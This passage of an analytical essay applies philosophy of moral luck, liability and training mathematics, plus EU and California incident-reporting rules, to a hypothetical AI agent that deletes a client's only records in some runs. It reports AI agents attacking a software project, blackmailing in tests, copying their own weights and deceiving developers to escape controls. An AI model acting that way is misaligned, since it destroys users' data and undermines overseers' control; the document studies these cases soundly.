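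Andrew Khoury asks why anyone should keep track of scope if it adds nothing to blame. Swenson's best answer is that it helps to decide who should pay. Suppose Neal and Chris both recklessly fire rockets into the air. Neal's burns down your house and Chris's lands harmlessly. They are equally blameworthy, but if only one of them can compensate you, it seems Neal should. This can't be only because Neal caused the damage. If Chris had fired his rocket by accident and both rockets had hit the house, Neal would still seem to be the one who should pay, even if an unrelated fraud made Chris equally blameworthy overall.

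Swenson also tentatively suggests why luck may determine who pays but not who deserves blame. Once the house has burned down, somebody has to bear the loss, and luck can reasonably help determine who. He understands blame as giving us a reason to make someone suffer when nobody has to. The client's records are like the house, because either the client bears the loss or somebody compensates it, and Birch is a better candidate than Alder to do so.

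Khoury takes a stricter view than Zimmerman, holding that people are responsible only for their willings, the mental part of an action. *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm* (2023) lists denying responsibility for outcomes among the main ways to resolve the conflict over resultant luck. One of Khoury's reasons involves an assassin who, without knowing it, is a brain in a vat. He believes he is aiming and firing a rifle, but there is no rifle and no victim. If he is as guilty as a real assassin, and guilty of the same things, neither is responsible for a death.

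For AI agents, this situation is close to ordinary. An agent that attacked a software project in the simulated test after the July incident could produce the same text as one attacking a real project. On Khoury's view, if models can will anything, the two agents would be guilty of the same thing, provided neither had recognised the simulation. The view also makes Alder and Birch equally responsible in both scope and degree, so Birch is not responsible for the lost records at all. That seems too strict, because it gives no good explanation of why Birch should be the one to compensate the client.

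David Enoch supports equal judgment by comparing it to how we judge rational choices. If a basketball coach gives the last shot of a tied game to the player most likely to score and he misses, she still chose well, because we judge her by the odds she had when she chose. Enoch argues that moral judgment can work the same way. He adds that we have reason to want such judgments, because how well someone chose predicts her future conduct better than the outcome does. Critics reply that people often do predict conduct from outcomes, rationally or not, and that outcomes matter on other accounts of what blame is for.

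Alder and Birch held the same hand and played it the same way, so by Enoch's comparison they deserve equal blame. By the same comparison, the runs deserve unequal blame if we judge each by its own choice. Given what the prompt contained, asking was a good move and deleting was a bad one, even if a backup had saved the records. But Enoch cares about choices because they help with prediction, and although a person's choice is often the best available guide to her later conduct, a model's measured rate is a better guide than a single choice. That rate is 12% for both runs, so anyone who blames in order to predict should treat them alike.

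Matthew Talbert uses theories of causation to reach a similar conclusion about outcomes, in a 2024 argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Two others shoot a hardier man, who dies only because both bullets hit him. If causation is a transfer of energy, each assassin in the first pair seems to have contributed more, because his shot was enough to kill. If causation is making a difference, each assassin in the second pair contributed more, because his victim would have lived without him. Talbert finds it implausible that we must choose between these theories before we know how blameworthy the assassins are. He concludes that the size of a causal contribution does not affect blameworthiness. Since an outcome could matter only through the agent's causal connection with it, he concludes that the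 outcome does not affect blameworthiness either.

The last step is open to question. All four assassins helped to cause a death on either theory, and someone could hold that being a cause at all adds to a person's blame, while the size of the contribution does not. Talbert's argument is more convincing against people who measure blame by causal share. If two software agents had each issued half of the commands that destroyed the records, we could decide how careless each had been without a theory of causation. His verdict, like Enoch's, is that Alder and Birch are equally blameworthy. But Birch's run contained a worse plan than Alder's, so Talbert's argument about outcomes does not clear that run.

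### What the model would have done

Giving the runs equal blame as well requires denying that luck in choices matters morally, as Zimmerman does. He thinks the Georg whose view is blocked is as blameworthy as George, because this Georg would have freely killed his target if the truck had not been there. On Zimmerman's view, this Georg is responsible to the same degree as George, although there is nothing he is responsible for. Like Richards's proposal, this view assumes that there is a fact about what a person would have done, which some libertarians deny.

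Resampling a model shows what it "would have done", in Zimmerman's phrase, but only as a probability. With different random draws, Alder's run would have deleted the folder about 12% of the time.

Zimmerman considers a similar case involving people. If there is a probability of 0.99 that Georg would have killed, he says, then either Georg is 99% as responsible as George, or there is a 99% chance that he is as responsible as George. Zimmerman leans towards the second option. That option means little for a model, because once we know the model's rate, there is no hidden fact left to be uncertain about. That leaves the first option, on which a model with a 5% deletion rate is 5% as blameworthy as one that always deletes.

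Hanna argues that neither option follows from the Control Principle and its corollary. If Georg would only probably have shot, he might have held back, so luck is not all that separates him from George. In Hanna's counterexample, the truck moves and Georg gets a clear shot but decides not to take it. He would still probably have shot in such circumstances, yet he is obviously not 99% as responsible as a murderer. One could reply that Georg cleared himself by holding back, but Hanna finds it absurd that someone could be guilty of what he would probably do and then absolve himself by not doing it, especially when the probability is low.

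Zimmerman's proportional blame is more plausible for a model than for any one of its runs. Alder's run is like the Georg who held back. It ended in a question, and it seems wrong to call it 12% guilty of a deletion it does not contain. But asking in one run does not clear the model, because its next run has the same 12% chance of a deletion.

Some arithmetic also supports the proportional rule. Suppose a deletion deserves 100 units of blame and a model causes one in 5% of runs. Assigning 5 units to every run gives 50,000 units over 10,000 runs. Assigning 100 units only when a deletion happens gives about the same total, since there will be around 500 deletions, with a standard deviation of 22. The two methods therefore give nearly the same total for a widely used model, but they differ widely in a single run, where the first always assigns 5 units and the second assigns either 0 or 100.

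But a 5% deletion rate does not generally make an agent 5% as blameworthy as one that always deletes, because blame also depends on why the deletions happen and what anyone could have done about them. A surgeon who loses 5% of her patients in a dangerous operation is not one-twentieth as blameworthy as a murderer. A company that could have removed a 5% deletion rate with one line of code seems much more blameworthy than one that tried everything and could not get below 5%. The 5% may also be an average of rates that differ widely between wordings of the prompt. A safer claim is that, if each deletion does the same harm, a 5% rate produces 5% of the expected harm of a 100% rate.

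Hanna's other cases show why it matters whether the agent tries to reduce the risk. Jimmy has promised his wife not to eat at McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. It would be strange to call him as culpable as a promise-breaker, since he is guarding against the weakness that would count against him. If he escaped blame only because he controls his route, as Zimmerman's defenders could say, he would become guilty once the restaurant closed, because he would no longer control whether he drove past it while it was open. A third company that knew about the 12% rate and refused to let the model delete files would be like Jimmy, and would deserve less blame than either Alder or Birch.

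In another case, Jenny grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never learned to resist tyranny. She would have collaborated if she had lived in a place like Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that Jenny is as culpable as an actual collaborator, because those conditions are too remote from her life. Models raise the same problem more sharply, because someone who tries enough prompts will probably find one that produces terrible behaviour. If every such prompt counted fully against a model, all models would look about equally guilty. Any sensible use of the rate therefore has to start with the situations a model is likely to face.

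### Expected desert

In a later paper Swenson looks for fairness in an agent's prospects before the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Alice, who comes across a drowning child, and Claire, who meets nobody on her walk. Alice has a 90% chance of completing the rescue. If she succeeds she deserves 10 units of praise, and if she does not attempt it she deserves 90 units of blame. Her expected desert is

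$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$$

This is the same as Claire's, so neither had an unfair advantage. The difference in what they end up deserving comes from Alice's free action. Swenson told his university, William & Mary, that people in good circumstances "get less credit for doing the right thing" because others expect more of them.

By the same rule, if a model has a chance *p* of deleting, its blame for deleting must be (1 − *p*)/*p* times its credit for asking. The table scales the two to add up to 100, as they do for Alice.

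| Chance of deletion | Credit for asking | Blame for deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 |
| 12% | 12 | 88 |
| 83% | 83 | 17 |
| 96% | 96 | 4 |
| 100% | none possible | 0 |

Alder's run would earn 12 units of credit and Birch's 88 units of blame, even though their prospects were equal beforehand. This way of assigning credit and blame makes sense for a person who finds it hard to do the right thing, but it has awkward results for a model. The more reliably a model destroys records, the less blame it deserves for each deletion, and a model that always does so deserves none. Over many runs, every model's credit and blame cancel out, so the totals can't be used to tell a careful model from a reckless one. A defender would have to say that a reckless model has a worse character without deserving more blame.

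Swenson's scheme also relies on Alice's free agency to explain why she receives praise or blame. In the server case, a random draw takes the place of that agency. Unless producing a token by chance is a way of exercising agency, the scheme is a fair lottery that Birch's run lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that someone can be blameworthy without exercising agency at all, for example by not noticing something he should have noticed. A model that deletes a folder because it never considered whether there was a backup looks more like this kind of case than like Alice deciding whether to swim.

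### Views on which luck adds to blame

Other philosophers accept that luck can make people more blameworthy, so they reject the corollary. Michael Moore notes that we resent people who harm us more than people who try to and fail, and that we feel guiltier when our own carelessness hurts someone. He thinks the best explanation is that the person who does the harm really is more blameworthy. His opponents explain these feelings in other ways, for instance as reflecting guesses about what was in the agent's mind.

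Moore also suggests that the Control Principle appeals to us because we confuse lack of control with freakishness. In ordinary speech, something is a matter of luck when it is far from "some moral baseline of the normal". If a gunman fires from close range and hits, nobody calls him lucky, although he could not control whether a hurricane-force wind would deflect the bullet. Moore thinks morality should be immune to freak events but need not be immune to everything we do not control.

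Moore's view gives different results for common and rare behaviour in models. Suppose one model blackmails people in 96% of runs of some test and another does so in one run in a million. The first model's blackmail is no more a matter of luck than the gunman's hit, but the second's is a freak event, and it would be harsh to blame that model heavily for it. A deletion that happens in 12% of runs is closer to the common case, since it is about as likely as three heads in a row, which nobody would call a freak event. So on Moore's view, both Birch and its run probably deserve more blame than Alder and its run.

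The baseline is hard to choose. A deletion may be common with this prompt but extremely rare across everything the model does. The baseline also changes with scale. A disaster with a one-in-ten-million chance per run is a freak event for one customer, but not for a developer whose customers make 100 million runs. Moore's view could then excuse the single run while blaming the company, which seems sensible.

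Michael Otsuka replaces the Control Principle with a weaker one, that a person is blameworthy only if he had enough control to have avoided all blame. If he had that control, luck can make him more blameworthy. Someone who drives recklessly has gambled, and if he kills a dog he may deserve more blame than an equally reckless driver who gets home safely. A careful driver who hits a dog has not gambled and deserves no blame. Birch gambled with a known rate of 12% when it could have asked for confirmation before deletions, so on this view it may deserve more blame than Alder. A company that had no way of discovering the rate would, like the careful driver, deserve no blame. Zimmerman's defenders can reply that the reckless driver who kills the dog is responsible for more than the one who gets home safely, but is no more blameworthy.

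Robert Hartman argues that people who accept that luck in circumstances can affect blame must also accept that luck in results can. He imagines three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, Off-Target fires but a bird stops the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills her target. If Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target because of luck, then by analogy Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. The equivalent for the server would be a run whose deletion command times out, one that deletes a folder with a backup, and one that deletes the only copy.

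Many people naturally judge Sneezy just as blameworthy as Off-Target, and for them the argument lacks the premise it starts from. The same goes for the case where the command timed out. Circumstances more plausibly matter when the lucky person never forms a plan, as with the man who moved to Argentina, but that case is also less like a bullet that misses. In Alder's run, the model never formed a plan to delete the folder, so the case is closer to the man in Argentina than to Sneezy. Hartman would blame Birch more than Alder, and the deleting run more than the asking run. The judgment about the runs looks well supported even if his analogy fails, because the model set out to do different things in each.

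Margaret Urban Walker argues that the Control Principle suits only an idealised, "pure" agent, who is responsible for nothing beyond her control. Others could not depend on such an agent. People need others who accept responsibilities beyond what they control, such as looking after a sick friend whose illness they did not cause. A pure Birch would tell its client that the draw was nobody's doing and leave the client to reconstruct the records. Walker's view therefore makes Birch responsible for more than Alder. Her view applies less well to the individual runs, because the run that deleted the records was over before anyone needed its help. Critics reply, correctly, that people who reject moral luck can still accept duties to reduce risks and to prepare themselves to act well. But these duties would be the same for Alder and Birch, so they would not explain why Birch in particular owes the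 client help.

### Agent-regret and taking responsibility

Some philosophers try to explain that debt without adding to Birch's blame. Williams used his example of a blameless lorry driver, which Kiener borrows, to describe what he called agent-regret. Any bystander may regret the death, but the driver also thinks that it would have been much better if he had done otherwise, and he may want to do something for the family that a bystander would not. We would think it strange if he felt no differently from a bystander, even though we do not blame him.

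Susan Wolf goes further and describes a virtue, which she calls nameless, of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires. In her view, we expect the driver who killed a child to feel and do more than an equally careless driver who didn't, and we can easily mistake this expectation for a judgment that the first driver deserves more blame.

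On Wolf's view, Birch and Alder deserve equal blame, but Birch has more to do. Birch should tell the client what happened, help rebuild the records and offer compensation without waiting for a court to find it at fault. Both companies are equally responsible for reducing the 12% rate, because Alder's next run is as dangerous as Birch's. A company that felt agent-regret only about harm that had already happened would neglect this. The model cannot take responsibility in the same way. An engineer could restore the run that deleted the records and get it to apologize, but the apology would not change the model's weights.

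Moore objects that if it is right for the unlucky driver to blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more blameworthy. Darren Domsky objects that we not only hope the unlucky driver will blame himself but also judge him to be worse. Wolf's account does better with companies than with drivers. A company can pay for damage and change its procedures without feeling guilt, so we can more easily ask more of Birch than of Alder without thinking worse of it.

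### Judgments that remain without blame

If Keshet is right and nobody can blame a model, then one run cannot deserve more blame than another, but we can still ask whether one company deserves more blame than another. Nagel feared that, once we see how far luck reaches, people's actions become events that "can be deplored or celebrated, but not blamed or praised". That may be the correct description of a model's actions, and it still leaves quite a lot to judge.

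We can still judge acts. Deleting a folder that might hold the only copy of something was the wrong response to a request for disk space, and asking was the right one. This is true whether or not the model controlled which response was sampled, just as a wrong answer in arithmetic is wrong however someone arrived at it. But the judgment depends on what the prompt contained. Robert Adams, who thinks we can be responsible for attitudes we do not control, requires that a person had enough information to appreciate what was at stake. If nothing in the server's files hinted that the records mattered, the deletion was a less serious error than if there had been a note about their importance.

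We can also judge states of affairs, since the loss of the records is bad however it came about.

Judgments of character also remain possible, even for philosophers who reject most moral luck. According to Hanna, Zimmerman distinguishes being culpable from being reprehensible and allows luck to affect only the second, and Enoch and Andrei Marmor take a similar position. A person's temperament can be cruel even if he is not at fault for having it. Similarly, an engineer can call a model careless if it deletes unexamined folders in 12% of runs, without asking whether it could help its training. This judgment applies equally to the model on both servers. Once Alder hears about Birch's client, it has as much reason as Birch to withdraw the model, although nothing has gone wrong on Alder's server.

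## Rewards, penalties and reporting rules that follow outcomes

Most legal systems would treat Alder and Birch differently, whatever philosophers conclude about blame, because only Birch's client has lost records to sue over. One can defend this without claiming that Birch deserves worse, by arguing that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause, or that a court can establish a loss more easily than a risk. Similar reasoning supports training methods that score a model's runs by how they ended and laws that make developers report accidents, though how well it works depends on the details of each rule.

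### Attempts and completed crimes

In California, an attempt usually carries half the prison term of the completed crime, so a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket can get a shorter sentence than one who finds a wallet. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why such an accident should reduce the punishment of someone who may be just as dangerous and wicked as a successful criminal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the case against punishing attempts less needs two premises: that luck in results does not affect blameworthiness, and that punishment should follow blameworthiness. A defender of lighter punishment for attempts can therefore accept the first premise and reject the second.

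The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote in 1962 as a template for state laws, prescribes the same punishment for many attempts as for the completed crimes, but for the gravest crimes, including murder, an attempt ranks one grade lower. The Code therefore treats most attempted burglaries like completed ones, but it treats an assassin who misses more leniently than one who kills. The difference is larger in civil law, where a careless driver who hits nobody owes no damages.

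### A lottery with matching odds

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis looked for a way to defend punishing successful crimes more severely than failed attempts while treating both criminals as equally guilty. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice, and only Dee hits.

Lewis first rejects several familiar defences. One is that without an extra penalty for success, a criminal who has missed has no reason not to try again. Lewis answers that a court could punish two attempts more severely than one, whether or not either succeeded. Another defence, which resembles the epistemic argument, is that wholehearted attempts are more likely to succeed, so success is a sign that the criminal planned carefully and tried hard. Lewis agrees that courts should punish an attempt more severely the more risk it imposed on the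 victim, but he finds success far too unreliable a sign of that risk. Even if older criminals tended to be more wholehearted, and age predicted this better than success does, it would be unjust to sentence people by their age.

His own proposal starts from an imaginary punishment and changes it a little at a time:

1. A court finds that a would-be murderer exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death. He draws a straw from a bundle of eight short ones and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. A man who imposed a 40% risk draws from four short straws and six long ones.
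2. An official draws the straws before the trial, so the result is ready if the court convicts.
3. Criminals who draw a long straw serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously.
4. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, and the criminal dies if the stand-in victim dies.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. The criminal dies if his victim died, and otherwise serves the short sentence.

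Lewis sees no difference in justice between any step and the next, and the last step is our existing practice. On this reading, the law punishes Dee and Dum equally by exposing each to a risk equal to the one he imposed. Dee loses the draw because his victim dies, but the death doesn't make him guiltier.

It is less clear that such a lottery is fair. In its defense, people accept lotteries when they cannot divide a burden, as when a country drafts soldiers by lot, and courts do not usually try to make equally guilty prisoners suffer equally. But the state would be adding to the inequalities that luck produces when it could leave them alone. Lewis thought the argument for fairness was winning, but when he considered whether the existing practice is just, he wrote, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

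A remark in one of Lewis's footnotes suggests an objection. If every attempted murder had a 50% chance of killing the victim, a court could execute the criminals whose victims survived instead of those whose victims died, and each criminal would face the same odds. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people who support the gap in punishment seem to care about the victim's death itself. Lewis could reply that he was trying to justify the practice, whatever people's reasons for supporting it.

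Lewis's case for the last step also depends on how hard it is to measure risk. A court cannot easily establish how likely a bullet was to kill, and using the crime itself as the lottery makes that unnecessary. He allows that matching the risk would be comparatively easy if the criminal had connected a bomb to a quantum randomiser. A language model is much more like that bomb than like a gunman, because an engineer can rerun it and count how often it produces the harmful output.

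Suppose the client's records are worth $50,000. Under a lottery like the one Lewis describes, Birch pays $50,000 and Alder pays nothing. Since the deletion rate is 12%, a regulator could instead charge each company $6,000 for running the model without a safeguard. The expected cost is the same, so both companies have the same reason to fix the problem. The certain charge is fairer, and 100 such companies would pay $600,000 into a fund, enough to compensate the average of 12 clients who would lose their records. But someone has to measure the deletion rate in each company's setup, and a court that waits for a client to complain can skip that work.

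### When the loser cannot pay

For a penalty after the event to encourage enough care, the company that loses the lottery has to be able to pay. Suppose a developer's product has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. If the developer is worth only $1 billion, it cannot lose more than that. With *p* for the probability of the disaster, *H* for the harm and *W* for what the firm is worth, its expected penalty is

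$$p \times \min(H, W) = 0.001 \times \$1\text{ billion} = \$1\text{ million}$$

A safeguard that costs $4 million and removes the risk would save the public $6 million on balance, but a firm that considers only its own money will not buy it. The firm also will not pay for a safeguard that reduces the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way. A developer worth $50 billion would face the full $10 million in expected liability, so the gap between expected harm and expected liability is largest for small firms with dangerous products.

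The gap widens when investigators might not trace the harm to the developer. If they identify the responsible firm only half the time, the penalty has to be twice the harm to have the same effect, so a firm that cannot pay $10 billion for a harm of that size would need to face a $20 billion penalty.

If a product has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, a regulator could charge the firm $10 million for the risk itself, which a firm worth $1 billion can afford. But the one in 1,000 figure would be a guess, because nobody can release a product a thousand times to see how often it leads to catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would leave the guess to an insurer, who loses money if it is too low. The insurer would then need to be able to pay $10 billion, and several such disasters at once could bankrupt it.

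A third option is to penalise the smaller events that can lead to a disaster. Suppose one in every 1,000 unsanctioned break-ins by an agent leads to $10 billion of harm. A charge of $10 million per break-in, whether or not it did any damage, equals the expected harm, and the firm can afford it. The charge also gives the developer feedback long before a catastrophe. This works only if the regulator learns about break-ins that did no damage.

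### Outcome scores in training

A company can read a penalty schedule and plan accordingly. Reinforcement learning instead applies the score directly to the model's weights, and most versions for language models build on a method called the policy gradient. For one run with score *R*, the update to the weights *θ* is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{run})$$

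The last factor is the direction of weight change that would most increase the probability of this run, *η* is the step size, and *b* is a number called the baseline. The earlier rule for adjusting logits after a single draw is the simplest case, with *b* set to 0.

The algorithm sees only the runs that the program happened to draw, but the update is still right on average. The gradient of log *P* is the gradient of *P* divided by *P*, so common runs, which produce more updates, get proportionally smaller ones. Averaged over all possible runs, the two effects cancel:

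$$\sum_{\text{runs}} P\,R\,\frac{\nabla P}{P} = \nabla \sum_{\text{runs}} P\,R$$

The right side is the direction that most increases the model's expected score. The average update therefore moves the model toward whatever scores well on average, although any single update may move it away.

Suppose a model can act cautiously, which always scores 0.5, or recklessly, which scores 1 in 95% of runs and −19 in the other 5%. The reckless act scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 on average, so caution is better. But if one cautious run is compared with one reckless run, the reckless run scores higher 95% of the time. The table shows the effect of a single update if the model is equally likely to choose either act at the start, the step size is 0.1 and there is no baseline.

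| What happens in the run | How often | Score | Chance of the reckless act afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts cautiously | 50% | 0.5 | 48.8% |
| The model acts recklessly and gets away with it | 47.5% | 1 | 52.5% |
| The model acts recklessly and causes a disaster | 2.5% | −19 | 13.0% |

Nearly half of all updates make recklessness more likely. The average update makes it less likely because the rare disasters carry so much weight, but the variation between updates is about twelve times as large as this average effect. The engineer would need around 600 runs before the average effect was twice its standard error. If a batch contains ten reckless runs, there is a 60% chance that none of them went wrong, in which case recklessness appears to work better in that batch.

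A baseline, subtracted from each run's score, is meant to reduce this noise. It is usually the model's average score, here 0.25, so a run is reinforced only if it scores above average. Subtracting a constant does not change the average update. The probabilities of all runs must add up to 1, so giving every run the same extra credit has no average effect on the weights.

How much a baseline helps depends on where the noise comes from. If someone added 10 points to every score in the example, the model would get a large push towards whichever act it had just drawn, good or bad. A baseline would remove that effect and cut the number of runs the engineer needs by a factor of about twelve. In the original example, it reduces the variation by less than 1%, because the noise there comes from luck in the consequences, which subtracting a constant can't remove.

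A developer could remove luck from the score by scoring each act on its expected result instead of its actual one. The program would stop each reckless run before the consequence, simulate what follows many times and use the average as the score. This takes a lot of computation when disasters are rare. After 100 simulations of a reckless act, the average still has a standard error of 0.44, almost as large as the gap of 0.5 between the two acts. The method also requires a simulation in which disasters occur at the right rate.

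Policy gradients are right on average only if the scores are. Developers sometimes limit the size of scores to keep training stable. If the worst possible score is −1, the reckless act averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and beats caution. Any limit less severe than −9 has the same effect. The firm worth $1 billion is in the same position, because it has no reason to care how far the harm exceeds what it can lose. Even without a limit, if the scoring program overlooks half of the disasters and gives each of those a 1, the two acts tie at 0.5. If it overlooks more, training favours recklessness. If a client discovers the missing records a week later, it is probably too late to change the score.

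### Learning from lucky successes

Some training methods get the example wrong even with perfect scores and unlimited data. One family trains a model on recorded runs labelled with their scores, then prompts it for a high-scoring run. In the example, every run that scored 1 was reckless, so prompting for a score of 1 always produces the reckless act, whose average score is 0. Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), for agents in games and other settings that involve chance. They proposed grouping the runs so that chance in the environment does not affect which group a run falls into, and labelling each run with its group's average score. The reckless runs would then all be labelled 0, including the ones that succeeded.

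A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its successful runs, has a milder form of the same weakness. If the developer keeps every run with a positive score, she discards the disasters, but it makes no difference whether a disaster scored −0.1 or −1,000. From 50 cautious runs and 50 reckless ones, she keeps all the cautious runs and, on average, 47.5 of the reckless ones, so imitation lowers the share of reckless runs only from 50% to 48.7%.

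Language models face a version of this problem when they answer questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing, since a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. It suggests stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 95% the deduction is 19 points, the same as the penalty in the example. A model that is 95% sure scores 0 on average whether it answers or abstains. A less confident model may still earn a point with a lucky guess, but it does better to abstain because guessing loses points on average.

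In mathematics, a model can also reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) raised this limitation of scoring final answers in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a second model to check proofs and used its verdicts as the score. Scoring the reasoning avoids rewarding lucky answers, but the checker makes its own errors, which the first model may learn to exploit.

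### What developers have to report

A regulator who wanted to charge developers for break-ins that did no damage would first have to learn about them. Incident reports could help if the rules covered such events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The laws in Europe and California are mostly narrower.

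In the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a hospital system recommends a lethal dose and a nurse catches the error in time, nobody has to report a serious incident under this definition. The third result is different because breaking the law is enough, so unlawful discrimination by a recruitment system could count as a serious incident even if the rejected applicants all found better jobs.

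The reporting rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, applies to companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. They must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. They must report even if the system only probably caused the harm, but the harm must normally have happened. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law across several countries that has harmed people's collective interests or is likely to. This is the only part of the rule that refers to harm that may not have happened yet, though it is unclear whether such an infringement must be reported if it is not also a serious incident.

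Until they report an incident to the authorities, companies may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes. This rule is particularly useful for language models, because investigators who have the original weights, prompt and settings can rerun the model and find out whether the incident was a fluke.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, and none is to the definition of a serious incident. But the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This probably delays the reporting duty in practice.

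Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields notes. They can meet it by following a voluntary code of practice, a copy of which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The breach alone triggers this deadline, whatever the thief or the model does afterward. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which keeps the report of what happened separate from the question of blame.

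California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm, but the fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

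| Rule | What triggers a report | Is actual harm necessary? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No, a breach is enough | 15 days |
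| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | No, a breach is enough | 5 days |
| SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control | Yes, death or injury | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Model deceives its developer to escape controls | No | 15 days |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The deleted folder falls far short of that, so it would not be reportable in California. It would probably not be reportable in Europe either, since an assistant that frees disk space is unlikely to count as high-risk.

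Some of the summer's incidents fit these categories better than others. Based on the published facts, the harmful change that Mythos 5 submitted in July led to none of the four results listed in the AI Act. The incident also seems to fall outside SB 53's fourth category, because the false identities deceived the project's maintainer, not the model's developer. The same model's PyPI package is more likely to fall under the code's cybersecurity category, because it led to a break-in at a company. Much of the difference between the two cases comes from how people outside the test responded.

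### Near misses

The European Commission lists early detection of risks as the first aim of its reporting rule, and accountability as another. A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs suits accountability better than early detection. Suppose one unsanctioned attack in 20 causes reportable harm. On average, the regulator would receive its first report at the twentieth attack, and there is a 60% chance that the first ten attacks would go unreported. The harmless attacks are as good evidence about the model as the harmful ones.

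The EU code defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Developers have to provide data on near misses only in a report about a serious incident, and only when the two seem connected. A developer whose model has had many near misses but no serious incident does not have to send a report under this part of the code.

A near miss is also harder to define for a model that samples than for a machine. When the model asks the administrator about the folder, there was still a 12% chance that the run would end in a deletion, so in one sense the records could have been lost. If that counted, almost every run of every model would be a near miss of something. A workable rule has to depend on what the model did, so that a run is a near miss if the model deleted the folder and a backup saved the records, but not if it asked. A regulator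 who counts near misses still sees only what the random draw produced. She could instead ask developers to report when the tested rate of some dangerous act rises above a limit, so that no single run would decide whether a report is due.

Reporting rates instead of individual cases would also keep the number of reports manageable. If a model produces a near miss in one run in 10,000 and customers make 100 million runs, a regulator who asked for every case would receive 10,000 reports. SB 53 already requires more general reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

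In both Europe and California, the reporting deadline starts when the company learns of the incident, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have to report one. California's SB 53 fines only large developers, and at most $1 million per violation. If a developer expects a report to cost it $5 million in lost contracts, the fine alone does not make reporting worthwhile, even if the state is certain to find out. The law's whistleblower protection may matter more, since it bars the company from retaliating against an employee who assesses the risk of such incidents and tells the Attorney General about an unreported one.
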